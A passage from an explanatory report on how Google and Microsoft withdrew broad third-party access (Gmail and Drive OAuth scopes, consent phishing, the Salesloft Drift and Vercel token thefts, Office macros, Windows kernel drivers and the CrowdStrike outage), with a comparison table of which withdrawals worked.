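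Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and assumed this ended its access. About 80 percent of those with connected apps rarely or never reviewed them, but after seeing the list, nearly everyone in the second survey wanted a reminder to review it at least once a year. Google's name also made some people less careful. "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," one said of an app that had only used Google's public API.

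Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* covers 20 organisations that use Google Workspace, the version of Gmail, Drive and Google's other services for employers. The median organisation had 1,760 grants. Across all the organisations, 51.5 percent of grants had gone unused for at least 90 days, and 1,526 of these still gave full access to Gmail. After the scheduling app Clockwise shut down in March 2026, it still had access to calendars and staff directories in dozens of accounts.

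Material Security sells software that finds and removes such grants, and its 20 organisations may not be typical. It explains that suspending a former employee's account does not by itself revoke the access that the employee gave to outside apps, and that most organisations do not revoke that access separately (Material Security).

Aaron Parecki, who co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft, told Security Point Break that grants last so long because designers wanted OAuth to be convenient. Users don't want to approve the same app every two days, but grants don't have to last forever. Renewing them once a year would take a user less than a minute per app.

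### Developers reading mail, and a flaw in Google+

In July 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google let hundreds of outside developers scan the inboxes of millions of Gmail users who had signed up for services such as price comparison and travel planning. According to eWeek's summary, *Criticism Prompts Google to Clarify Policies on Gmail Content Access* (2018), computers did most of the scanning, often to collect information for marketers, but in several cases the developers' employees had read the unredacted emails of thousands of people.

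Google replied that it vetted developers before they could access Gmail, and that users had to give explicit permission. The newspaper, which had interviewed more than two dozen current and former employees of email app companies, reported that Google seldom enforced its rules. Both accounts can be true. Someone who agrees to let a shopping app read their mail has given explicit permission, but probably expects only software to scan it for receipts.

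Google was already reviewing outside access when the newspaper's report appeared. The review, Project Strobe, began at the start of 2018 and also produced the limits on access to Android text messages and call histories. The report must still have made it harder for Google to leave Gmail access unchanged.

In March 2018 the review found a bug in Google+, the company's social network. Users could give an app their own profile data and their friends' public profile information. The bug also gave apps access to profile fields that friends had shared with the user but not made public, such as their email address, occupation or age. This resembled the friends data available to apps on Facebook, but it was much smaller in scale and Google had not intended it.

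Google fixed the bug immediately but did not announce it until 8 October. Google's *Project Strobe* estimated that up to 500,000 accounts were affected and that 438 apps might have used the API. Google kept the API's logs for only two weeks, so the estimate covers the two weeks before the fix. The company found no evidence that any developer had misused the data, but it could not have found much with such short records.

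In the same announcement, Google said it would close the consumer version of Google+, which few people used. After a later bug exposed more data for six days, Google moved the closure from August 2019 to April and promised to shut down every Google+ API within 90 days. This was one of the most complete withdrawals of access in any of these cases. It was easy because Google+ had failed, and Google could not do the same with Gmail.

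### What Google required from 2019

Google allowed only certain kinds of apps to use some Gmail scopes, which it now calls restricted scopes. These scopes include full mailbox access and reading all mail, but not send-only access. Email programs, backup services and productivity tools could apply. The calendar app from the earlier example would probably qualify as a productivity tool, but a company that collected people's receipts to sell market research would not.

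Google also limited what developers could do with the mail. In Wen's example, an app could gather a user's expenses from their email for that user's benefit, but could not pass the data on for market research. Developers could no longer sell mail data for advertising, and their employees could read messages only in strictly limited circumstances. Google has since banned developers from using this data to train general-purpose AI models.

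An app that sent restricted data to its own servers needed a security assessment by an outside company that Google had approved. The assessors tried to break into the app and its network, examined the developer's plans for dealing with a breach, and checked that the developer could delete a user's data. Google put the fee at $15,000 to $75,000 or more, and the developer had to pay it even if the app failed. Apps that kept all data on the user's device could avoid the full assessment, which was sensible because they had no central store of mail to steal.

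Developers had to submit their apps for review by 15 February 2019. Existing apps had until the end of 2019 to complete the security assessment, and Google requires a new one every year. Google launched the Gmail API in 2014, so developers had at least five years of access to mailboxes before these rules took full effect. Wen's announcement did not tell developers to delete mail they had already copied.

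The rules applied only to consumer accounts. For work accounts, Google left the decision to each organisation's administrators, who could already control which apps employees connected. Administrators are better placed than individual users to judge an app, but Material Security's figures suggest that many don't review the apps their employees connect.

Google also promised consumers a separate consent screen for each permission, so they could share their calendar with an app but keep their files private. This change had made little progress by September 2021. Balash and colleagues found that Dropbox and Zoom still asked users to accept all the permissions or none, as Android apps had before 2015.

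### How Drive's per-file scope works

In May 2019 Google announced that it would extend the Gmail rules to Drive early the next year (Smith, 2019, *Update on Project Strobe*). Drive already had a scope that covers only individual files, which was a better alternative to full access than Gmail had.

Suppose someone wants to edit a photo from their Drive in an outside app. The app opens the Google Picker, a window that lists the person's files. Google runs the window, so the app doesn't get the list. When the person selects the photo, Google adds that one file to those the app's token can open. If the app then requests a tax return in the same folder, Google's server refuses. This is the "trusted UI" that Felt and colleagues recommended for phones in 2012.

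The per-file scope existed years before Google pushed developers to use it. In the 2016 study, it could have replaced an unnecessarily broad permission in 48 of the 100 apps. Forty-one apps requested the per-file scope and needed it, but 16 of them also requested full access, which made the narrow scope pointless.

In 2020, Google advised developers to move to the per-file Drive scope. It also began requiring those who still wanted broad access to go through verification and, if they handled the data on servers, a security assessment (Li, in *Google Drive limiting third-party access to user data*). Backup services have a good reason to want broad access, since users would otherwise have to select every file by hand.

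Access to mail is harder to limit this way. Users can select individual files to share with an app, but having to select each flight confirmation would defeat the purpose of an app meant to find them. The nearest equivalent is a Gmail add-on, which gets access to a message only when the user takes an action. This works for an app that saves an open email to a customer database, but not for one that runs in the background.

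Broad access to Drive also remains common at work, where Google's rules did not apply. Material Security counted 8,968 grants with full Drive access in its 20 organisations, about twice the number with full Gmail access.

### A developer's year with the new rules

The developer of GMass, a tool for sending bulk email through Gmail, kept a public diary titled *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*. It begins on 7 February 2019, when Google asked why the app needed the full-mailbox scope. Google then requested a video, branding changes and another video. In April it told the developer that the app needed a security assessment. The developer offered to use fewer scopes if Google would waive the assessment, but Google refused.

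The assessment began in late August, and on the first day the assessors found a critical flaw of a kind that can let an attacker send commands to an app's database. The developer fixed it that evening. GMass got its approval in October, eight months after Google's first email. This is only one app, but it had access to its users' entire mailboxes, and the fact that an outside expert could find a critical flaw in a day is a strong argument for the assessments, even though the process was tedious.

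The costs fell hardest on small developers. The same person decided not to pay for assessments of their two other apps, which made no money. One, SearchMyEmail, stayed "unverified", a status that limits an app to 100 users and shows them a warning before its consent screen. The other, Wordzen, had about 25 active users. It missed the deadline at the end of 2019, but in January Google's developer console still listed its full-mailbox scope as approved. Google withdrew the approval on 13 January 2020.

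A two-week overrun for an app with 25 users did little harm. A more serious fault was that the system discouraged developers from giving up access. GMass (2020) explained that Google approved each scope separately. If an app with approval for the full mailbox switched to a narrower restricted scope, Google would treat it as unverified until it had gone through another review. A developer who discovered that an app needed less access could avoid that review by keeping the broader scope.

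Google has not published a count of the apps that lost access to Gmail or Drive. The 98 percent fall in Android apps with access to text messages and call histories is a poor guide to that number, because any number of mail apps could keep the full-mailbox scope if they had an acceptable purpose and could pay for the assessment. The assessors told the GMass developer in August 2019 that they had done "tens" of assessments and that no company had failed so far. Some developers must have given up before being assessed, but nobody outside Google knows how many.

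### A genuine consent screen for a fake Google Docs

Google's rules targeted developers who collected too much data or stored it carelessly. Criminals can ignore those rules and use consent phishing, in which they persuade people to grant access to a malicious app. The victim sees Google's genuine consent screen, so checking the web address doesn't help, and the attacker never needs a password.

The best-known example spread on 3 May 2017. People received an email, often from someone they knew, inviting them to open a shared document in Google Docs. A button in the email took them to a real Google consent screen, where an app posing as Google Docs requested access to their account (Threatpost). If they agreed, the app sent the same invitation to their contacts.

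Google stopped the attack within about an hour and said it affected fewer than 0.1 percent of Gmail users, in a statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017). Gmail had more than a billion users, so that could still be around a million people. Changing a password didn't help, because the app's token still worked until somebody removed the app's permission (SecurityWeek). *Protecting You Against Phishing* (Risher, 2017) reported that Google removed the permission for everyone at once. A platform that can revoke all of an app's tokens can stop an attack much faster than millions of users could, but it can't retrieve contact lists the app has already taken.

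Before this, a developer could give an app a name that made it look like a Google product. A week later, Google tightened its registration process and told developers not to copy other apps' names (Agarwal, *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users*, 2017). That July, it introduced the warning screen for unverified apps, which appears before the list of permissions (eWeek, *Google Strengthens Protections Against Unverified Web Apps*, 2017).

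The warning is deliberately awkward to dismiss. Users have to click "Advanced" to find the option to continue. The GMass developer thought the warning frightened people unnecessarily, so he made an animation for SearchMyEmail that showed new users where to click, and a criminal could do the same. The attacker who took over Cyberhaven's browser extension in December 2024 also used a real Google consent screen, so the method still worked more than seven years after the fake Google Docs.

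### Salesloft Drift: one theft, hundreds of companies

An attacker can also skip the consent screen and steal tokens already issued to a legitimate app. Salesloft sells a chatbot called Drift, which companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift's servers held their tokens.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The attacker then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

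The attacker used these tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

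Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, but didn't tell them that the old tokens had been stolen, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Customers needed to know because the attacker was searching the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems, which customers had sometimes written into support requests. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those passwords and keys, and only the customers could replace them. Google didn't publish its warning until 26 August.

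Salesforce could have accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's internet addresses. Salesloft later told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, while the attacker had often connected through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The restriction would have blocked those Tor connections. It might not have stopped an attacker who had already broken into Drift's servers and could send requests from there, but that would have been slower and easier for Salesloft to notice.

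### From Context.ai to Vercel, link by link

The breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, began with one employee granting access to Context.ai's "AI Office Suite". Context.ai had released the product in June 2025, and its AI agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Between them, the two companies described most of the sequence of events in statements published in April 2026.

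1. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All". Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Vercel's administrators could have required approval for new apps, which would have ended the story here. Narrower scopes would have made the token much less useful.

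2. An intruder got into Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud, where the company discovered the break-in in March 2026. Trend Micro traces it to Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved login details, which infected a Context.ai computer in about February. Login details that expired within hours would have given the malware less to steal.

3. While inside, the intruder probably copied OAuth tokens for some of the product's users. Context.ai shut down the cloud systems and the product, but Google could still accept the tokens. The company did not realise the intruder had taken them until April, after Vercel contacted it. It should have revoked every token as soon as it found the break-in. Neither company has given the date on which the attacker used the Vercel employee's token, so it is unclear whether this would have been early enough.

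4. The attacker used the token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there. Google could have prevented this with tokens that work only together with a secret key belonging to the app, provided the intruder had not stolen that key as well. Neither statement explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole account.

5. Control of the Google account gave the attacker access to the employee's account on Vercel's own service, according to Vercel (2026). A separate sign-in with a physical security key would probably have blocked this step, since the attacker had the employee's Google account but not the objects in their pocket.

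6. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a website needs in order to run, and often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back, and the attacker got only variables without this mark. If every variable had been sensitive unless the customer chose otherwise, there would have been much less to read. Tighter limits on what one employee's account could reach would have helped too.

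Context.ai offered its product to consumers, so Google may have reviewed the app before anyone at Vercel used it, but neither Google nor Context.ai has said whether that happened. A yearly assessment might have found weaknesses in how Context.ai stored its tokens, but it would not have stopped a Vercel employee from sharing an entire work account with a product Vercel had never bought.

Vercel first found a limited group of affected customers, then a small number more. It told them to replace any exposed keys and warned that deleting their Vercel account would not be enough, because the stolen keys could still give access to other companies' systems. The theft may also have affected hundreds of Context.ai's app users across many organisations, so Vercel published the app's identifier to let administrators elsewhere search for it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, six months after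 announcing it.

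## Office macros and kernel drivers: system access that lasted for decades

An attacker who gets someone to run a malicious macro in a Word document may be able to take over the whole computer, whereas a stolen Gmail token lets an attacker read that person's mail. Microsoft has let documents contain macros, which are small programs, since the early 1990s. For about as long, it has let other companies run code in the kernel, the central part of Windows. Microsoft began blocking macros from the internet by default only in 2022, and security companies are only now beginning to move their products out of the kernel.

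### What a macro can do

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Most macros use Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a language Microsoft introduced in Excel in 1993 and later added to its other Office programs. Excel also has an older kind, called Excel 4.0 or XL4 macros.

An accountant might write a macro that collects figures from twenty spreadsheets into a monthly report. The macro is part of the file, so anyone who receives the file can use the macro too. The accountant can also set it to run as soon as someone opens the file, for instance to fetch the latest figures.

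A VBA macro in an Office document can change other files, download software and start programs, with all the rights of the person who opened the document. Unlike Android apps and browser extensions, macros don't have to declare their permissions, so a macro that adds up a column has the same access as one that installs a program.

Virus writers were exploiting Word macros by 1995, when the Concept virus spread through documents but did little except copy itself. In March 1999 the Melissa virus emailed itself to the first fifty people in each victim's address book, and the traffic overwhelmed some companies' mail servers.

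### Warnings that users could click away

Microsoft first responded with an approval prompt in Word 97, which could warn users that a document contained macros and let them open it with the macros switched off. Office disabled macros by default starting with the 2003 version, according to Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature*, but users could switch them back on, and attackers persuaded many to do so with well-crafted documents.

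In later versions the warning was a bar above the document with a button marked "Enable content". Kellie Eickmeyer, a product manager at Microsoft, described the weakness in 2022: "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button" (BetaNews' *Microsoft will disable Office VBA macros by default to block malware*). Criminals used the document itself to counter Microsoft's warning, typically by showing a blurred invoice with instructions to enable the content in order to read it. People who used macros at work had also clicked the same button many times without harm.

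With Office 2016, Microsoft let company administrators block macros in files from the internet, so that employees could not enable them. The safeguard was good but off by default, and small businesses and home users were the least likely to have an administrator to turn it on. Sophos' *Office macro security* noted that turning it on was not straightforward, especially for them.

Criminals kept using macros on a large scale. The email security company Proofpoint counted more than 700 attack campaigns that used VBA macros in 2021 and almost as many that used Excel 4.0 macros, according to Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023).

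### How the default block works

Microsoft disabled Excel 4.0 macros by default in January 2022, and the next month it announced that Office would also block VBA macros in files from the internet (Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022)). Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the checks that apply when, for example, an employee opens an emailed spreadsheet containing a macro.

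1. When the employee saves the attachment, Windows adds the Mark of the Web, a hidden label recording that the file came from the internet.

2. Office checks whether the file is in a trusted location, such as a folder the company has set aside for its own reports. If it is, the macro runs.

3. If not, Office checks whether the macro has a digital signature from a publisher that this computer already trusts. If it does, the macro runs.

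4. Office then follows any rule an administrator has set for such files.

5. If there is no rule, Office checks whether the user enabled this document's macros before the change. If so, they still run.

6. Otherwise Office blocks the macro. The new banner has a "Learn More" button but no button to enable the content.

The employee can still run the macro by closing the file, opening its properties in Windows and ticking "Unblock". A criminal can put those instructions in the document, but they are harder to follow than "click the yellow bar", and each extra step gives the employee another chance to become suspicious.

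With the fifth check, Microsoft left existing permissions in place. This matters less than it would for an app or a browser extension. A spreadsheet on someone's disk doesn't normally receive new code from its author, so one that was harmless in 2019 is probably still harmless.

However, Windows cannot store the mark on disks that use the older FAT32 format, and files that OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, copies to a computer automatically do not get it. The change also does not apply to Office on Macs and phones.

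### Three weeks in July 2022

Microsoft began the change in a preview version of Office on 12 April 2022. NoLongerSet's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reported that on 6 July a user commented under the original announcement to ask whether Microsoft had undone the change, and a Microsoft employee confirmed that it had. Eickmeyer then said the reversal was temporary and followed "user feedback", in a statement reproduced by ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022).

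Some of Microsoft's clients had complained about the default block on macros, and security experts then criticised its removal, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. The experts' criticism probably mattered because this time someone spoke up for the people the block protected.

The main roll-out started on 27 July. Companies that take Office updates only twice a year got the block in January 2023, and the planning program Project got it in August 2024. Sophos put the delay at close to 25 years, though it was 29 years from the first version of Excel with VBA to the main roll-out.

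### Fewer macros, more shortcuts and disk images

Attackers changed their methods quickly. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro use in the attacks the company tracked fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA macros alone, the company's monthly count fell from just under 70 campaigns to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly.

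These figures end a month before the main roll-out of the block began, though they are often cited as proof that it worked. Attackers were probably preparing for the change, which Microsoft had announced, and the Excel 4.0 block was already in force. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, wrote in its *TTP Advisory* (2022) that the Excel 4.0 block was "almost certainly" why criminals were changing their methods. A few large gangs also strongly influence the monthly numbers. Excel 4.0 attacks jumped in March 2022, for instance, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy.

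Over the same nine months, Proofpoint saw campaigns with container files or Windows shortcuts increase by nearly 175 percent. A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO disk image. When someone downloaded a disk image, Windows marked the image but not the spreadsheet inside it, so Office treated the spreadsheet as a local file and showed the old bar with its "Enable content" button. Attackers could also leave out the macro and put a program or a shortcut in the container. Campaigns with shortcut files increased by 1,675 percent, though from what must have been a very low base.

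In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey reported that Sophos had also detected fewer malicious Office files and more attacks through archives, including obscure formats such as ARJ and ACE. In early 2023, several gangs tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March and thought the likely reason was Microsoft's move in April to block dangerous files inside OneNote documents. Other groups hid malicious code in web-page attachments or used PDFs, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

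The block did more than move the problem elsewhere. Macros had given criminals a cheap and reliable method for decades, but Proofpoint's researchers later found that attackers no longer used "static, predictable attack chains". Criminals now had to find a new method every few months, which took time and money. But Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than infected computers, so its figures don't show how many people the block protected from infection.

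Unlike the 2016 option, the default setting also covered people who had never heard of macros. The accountant could still run macros in their own files, which carry no mark.

### Code in the kernel

A modern processor runs software in at least two modes. In user mode, where Word and its macros run, each program has its own area of memory and has to go through the operating system to open a file or use the network. In kernel mode, code can read and change any memory on the machine and control the hardware directly.

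Outside companies put code in the Windows kernel by writing drivers. Most drivers operate hardware, such as a graphics card, but a driver doesn't have to. If a user-mode program fails, Windows closes it and everything else continues, but a failed driver may already have damaged the operating system's own memory, so Windows stops the whole machine and shows a blue screen.

Security companies accepted this risk because the kernel is a very good place to watch for malware. A driver can inspect a file before another program opens it, and block it from opening. It can also load before most other software at startup, and malware running in user mode has a hard time shutting it down.

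### The dispute over Windows Vista

Many security products once altered the Windows kernel itself. For example, they replaced entries in the table that Windows uses to find its own functions, so that their code ran first whenever a program tried to open a file. Microsoft never supported this technique. It could make Windows unstable, and malware also used it to hide.

In 2005 Microsoft added Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard, to 64-bit versions of Windows. It regularly checks important parts of the kernel and crashes the machine if something has altered them. Drivers could still run in the kernel, but they could no longer change those parts of it.

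Few people used 64-bit Windows at first, so the dispute over PatchGuard came only in 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. Symantec and McAfee, the two biggest security companies, objected that PatchGuard would stop them from detecting some attacks and protecting their own products. McAfee took out a full-page newspaper advertisement. Sophos, a smaller competitor, said PatchGuard did not make its software less effective. Microsoft had just begun selling its own security product, which made its motives look worse. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law and had fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004, warned that shutting out rivals could leave users less safe.

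In October 2006 Microsoft agreed to build new interfaces for the security companies while keeping PatchGuard. It delivered the interfaces with Vista's first major update in 2008. For instance, the companies got a documented way to detect that a program was starting and stop it. But the interfaces were for drivers, so security products still ran inside the kernel, though they no longer altered it.

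### What Microsoft promised in 2009

In December 2009 Microsoft settled another European case, mainly about web browsers. Alongside the settlement it published an undertaking on how its products would work with other companies' software. In it, Microsoft promised to document any Windows interface that its own security products used and to make it available to competing products.

This promise became controversial after the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024. A Microsoft spokesperson told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's agreement with the Commission prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off its system. The Commission answered that Microsoft could change its security design as long as it respected competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised such a concern.

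The Commission has the better argument, because the undertaking required equal access, not kernel access. Microsoft could have moved Defender into user mode and offered competitors the same interfaces, but it could not keep Defender in the kernel while denying competitors the same access. The undertaking was also separate from the browser commitments that the Commission made legally binding. Still, given its history with EU regulators, Microsoft had reason to expect a fight over any change that hurt rival security products, and closing the kernel would also have required years of work on Defender.

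### CrowdStrike: one faulty file and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that many large organisations use. On 19 July 2024 it sent Falcon's Windows users a small file with new instructions for detecting attacks. One rule in the file used 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon's driver tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

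CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed kept crashing, because the driver loaded and read the file each time they started. Staff often had to go to each computer, start it in recovery mode and delete the file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The file crashed 8.5 million PCs, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026). Microsoft put that at less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

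Least privilege also limits the damage from accidents like this one, which involved no attacker. Had Falcon run in user mode, the same mistake would probably have crashed Falcon but left the computers running with less protection.

Microsoft had tested and signed the driver, but not the file. Like the owner of a browser extension, CrowdStrike could change what its approved software did without another review. A gradual release would have been the easiest safeguard. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one computer in a thousand and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and stopped the release.

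### Apple's replacement came first

Apple had already moved most such software out of its kernel. Other companies had been able to add kernel extensions, Apple's equivalent of drivers, since the first version of Mac OS X in 2001. In 2017 Apple began requiring the user to approve each new developer's extensions. In 2019 it released replacements that run in user mode. One of them, Endpoint Security, notifies a security product when a program starts or opens a file, and lets the product block the action. Others support network filters and some kinds of hardware.

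Apple began to close the kernel only after that. In early 2020 Macs started warning users about extensions that would stop working, and the version of macOS released that November blocked, by default, extensions for which Apple had provided a replacement. On Macs with Apple's own processors, using another company's kernel extension requires restarting into recovery mode and lowering the computer's security setting, which a few people with unusual hardware still do.

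Apple's new default came nineteen years after the first kernel extensions, but only about one year after their replacement. CrowdStrike moved its Mac product to Endpoint Security. Macs had no trouble in July 2024, but the faulty file went only to Windows machines, so this is weaker evidence for Apple's design than it seems.

Apple also had an easier job. It makes every Mac, so it has far fewer kinds of hardware to support, and Mac users are used to losing old software when they upgrade. It had no large security business that rivals could accuse it of favouring.

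### Windows gets a way out of the kernel

Microsoft met the security companies in September 2024, two months after the failure. Partners and regulators had pressed it not to change kernel access on its own, according to techyes' *Microsoft windows security kernel access features crowdstrike*. This time Microsoft designed the replacement with its competitors, and by June 2025 it was preparing a private test version (SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025)). It also began requiring the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, which addresses what went wrong at CrowdStrike more directly than the replacement does.

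The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It works much like Apple's Endpoint Security. Windows itself watches files, programs, the registry (its database of settings) and certain internal objects, and notifies the security product, which runs in user mode and can block what it finds. Windows can recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

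Eight products have release dates, most of them in 2027. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs before the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike's Falcon is due in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft expects to preview Defender on the platform in the same quarter, which should make it harder for rivals to complain of unequal treatment.

But these products may keep some code in the kernel. Cimpanu describes the move as partial, and a CrowdStrike executive quoted by Microsoft said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" Falcon already has. If Falcon uses the new platform but keeps its driver, it could still crash a computer the way it did in 2024. Microsoft has not announced a date after which Windows will block security drivers.

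So far Microsoft has introduced a replacement interface but, unlike Apple, hasn't changed the default. A replacement removes the best argument for keeping the old access, which is that legitimate products have no other way to work, but it doesn't make anyone give that access up. Apple needed a new default for that, as Google did when it moved browser extensions to Manifest V3. Windows has let outside companies run drivers in its kernel since at least 1993, when Microsoft released Windows NT, and this access has no end date.

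### A new default for old drivers

Microsoft has been firmer about some older drivers. In the early 2000s, it let outside companies issue certificates that developers could use to sign their own kernel code. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, admits that this "cross-signing" came with "zero assurances" about the security of the code. Developers had to guard their own signing keys, and thieves obtained some of them.

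Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, and all the certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust many drivers that developers had already signed.

Recent versions of Windows stopped trusting these drivers by default with the April 2026 update. They still accept drivers that have passed Microsoft's tests, as well as older drivers on an exception list, which are widely used and have a good reputation. Microsoft based the list on two years of data on which drivers computers load. Unlike Facebook, it announced the exceptions in advance. Companies can also authorise private drivers for their own machines.

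To avoid breaking anything, Windows first monitors the drivers on each computer without blocking them. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, blocking starts after 100 hours of use and at least three restarts, if no driver that the policy would forbid has loaded in that time. If one does load, both counts reset to zero.

This is a considerate way to change a default, because an old but essential laboratory instrument won't suddenly stop working. But a computer that regularly loads an untrusted driver may never get the protection. The count alone doesn't show whether the driver belongs to a laboratory instrument or to an attacker, and malware that loads such a driver during the trial period would also restart that period.

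Changing hardware drivers in general will take much longer. In May 2026 Microsoft set out plans to help other companies move their drivers into user mode or replace them with standard drivers that Microsoft writes. Microsoft's *Raising the bar together* (2026) counts tens of thousands of active driver families from thousands of companies, and many of those companies have little reason to rewrite drivers for hardware they no longer sell.

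## Which withdrawals of access worked, and why

Facebook, Google and Microsoft all eventually withdrew some access, but their withdrawals differ widely on the five questions used to judge them. Android and Microsoft have two rows each because they ended one kind of access more firmly than another.

| Access | New grants stopped? | Existing grants ended? | Exceptions | Data recovered or damage repaired? | Years open |
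|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends' data | April 2014, for new apps | April 2015 | More than two dozen developers, in secret, some until June 2018 | No, only written promises to delete | 5 (2010–2015), or 8 with the exceptions |
| Android: every permission at installation | 2015 for apps built for Android 6, 2018 for new apps on Google Play, 2023 for the rest | No, though Android 10 and later ask users to review them | Until 2023, any app from outside Google Play that declared an old version | No | 15 (2008–2023) |
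| Android: text messages and call histories | Yes, on Google Play, under a rule announced in October 2018 | Yes, for 98 percent of apps that had access | Default calling and messaging apps, some others, and apps from outside the store | No | About 10 |
| Chrome: Manifest V2 extensions | January 2022, for public extensions | July 2025, for most users | Extensions that companies and schools install can still block requests live | No | 13 (2012–2025) |
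| Gmail: whole mailbox | February 2019, for apps that missed Google's review | March 2019, for the same apps | Approved apps and work accounts | No | At least 5 (2014–2019) |
| Office macros from the internet | July 2022, by default | No, if the user had already enabled the document | Trusted folders and publishers, company rules, Macs and phones | No | 29 (1993–2022) |
| Windows kernel drivers | No | Only some old drivers, from April 2026 | A published list of widely used old drivers | Crashed computers, often by hand | At least 33, with no end date |

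### Three meanings of "it worked"

When a company says a withdrawal worked, it may mean that nobody new can get the access, that those who had it have lost it, or that someone has repaired the harm. Most of these withdrawals at least partly stopped new access. Kernel drivers are the clearest failure, since a security company can still write a new one.

Results were more mixed for access that platforms had already granted. Facebook ended it for ordinary developers at a single deadline, and Google ended it for Manifest V2 extensions and for Gmail apps that missed its review. But Android apps built for older versions kept their permissions, and Office documents whose macros people had already enabled kept theirs, though the Office exception mattered less.

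None of the withdrawals recovered data that had already been copied. Digiday's *'The data hasn't gone away'* suggested that Facebook could at least make the copies less useful by giving people new user IDs. But the copies would still have contained names and birthdays, which advertisers could use to find the same people on Facebook. Customers of Salesloft and Vercel were better placed in one respect, because their stolen passwords and keys, unlike birthdays, could be replaced.

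A withdrawal can also remove the access it targets but leave more dangerous access in place. Google fully removed Manifest V2, but an extension with permission for all sites can still read every page its user opens.

### Five explanations, tested on the cases

Controlling a single point, such as a store or a server, makes it possible for a company to withdraw access, but the company also has to want to. Every request for friends' data went through Facebook's servers, so Facebook could cut off ordinary apps without anyone installing an update. Google Play gave Google similar power over apps that read text messages. Google also controlled both Chrome and its extension store, yet it took almost seven years after announcing Manifest V3 to switch off Manifest V2 for most users. Facebook could have cut off the two dozen favoured developers as easily as it did ordinary apps.

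Withdrawing access can be easier when developers have a narrower replacement to move to. Apple had one ready about a year before it blocked most kernel extensions by default, and the change went fairly smoothly. Chrome's first attempt went badly, partly because Manifest V3 still lacked functions that some extensions needed. Google Drive doesn't fit this explanation, because its per-file scope had existed for years and many developers still requested access to all files. Facebook closed access to friends' data without offering anything comparable. A replacement probably affects how much a withdrawal disrupts developers more than whether it happens.

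Setting a date after which old versions would stop working helped Facebook a great deal when it withdrew access in 2015. Android set no such date when it introduced permission prompts that year, and in 2018 most people in one large sample still had an app that avoided them. Macros are an exception, because criminals moved away from them even though Microsoft never set a date on which old documents would stop working. The date also has to be credible. Google set one for Manifest V2 in 2023 and then paused it, so the developers who had waited turned out to be right.

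How easily the wrong people can qualify for an exception matters more than the number of exceptions. Having few seems to help with text messages, where Google mostly limited access to apps the user had chosen as the default. Facebook also had few exceptions, but its favoured developers could get friends' photos and religion for up to three more years. The macro block has many exceptions and works reasonably well, because a criminal's emailed invoice rarely qualifies for any of them. On Android, any developer could qualify for an exception by declaring an old version.

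Outside pressure is the least reliable of the five explanations. It fits the Windows case, where Microsoft met with security companies two months after the CrowdStrike failure and began designing a replacement. But apps kept receiving friends' data for almost three years after the FTC's 2012 order against Facebook. Pressure can also work against users. In July 2022, complaints from customers led Microsoft to suspend the macro block.

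Seven cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially since several factors usually changed together. For example, Chrome developers got a better replacement and a firmer deadline in the same year. The explanation that best fits the record is that withdrawals worked when the company kept its deadline, applied it to software already in use, and enforced it somewhere developers couldn't avoid. Facebook's 2015 shutdown, the Gmail review and the final removal of Manifest V2 met all three conditions. The first Android prompts did not, and neither do Windows security drivers.

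### Twitter and Reddit ended free access within months

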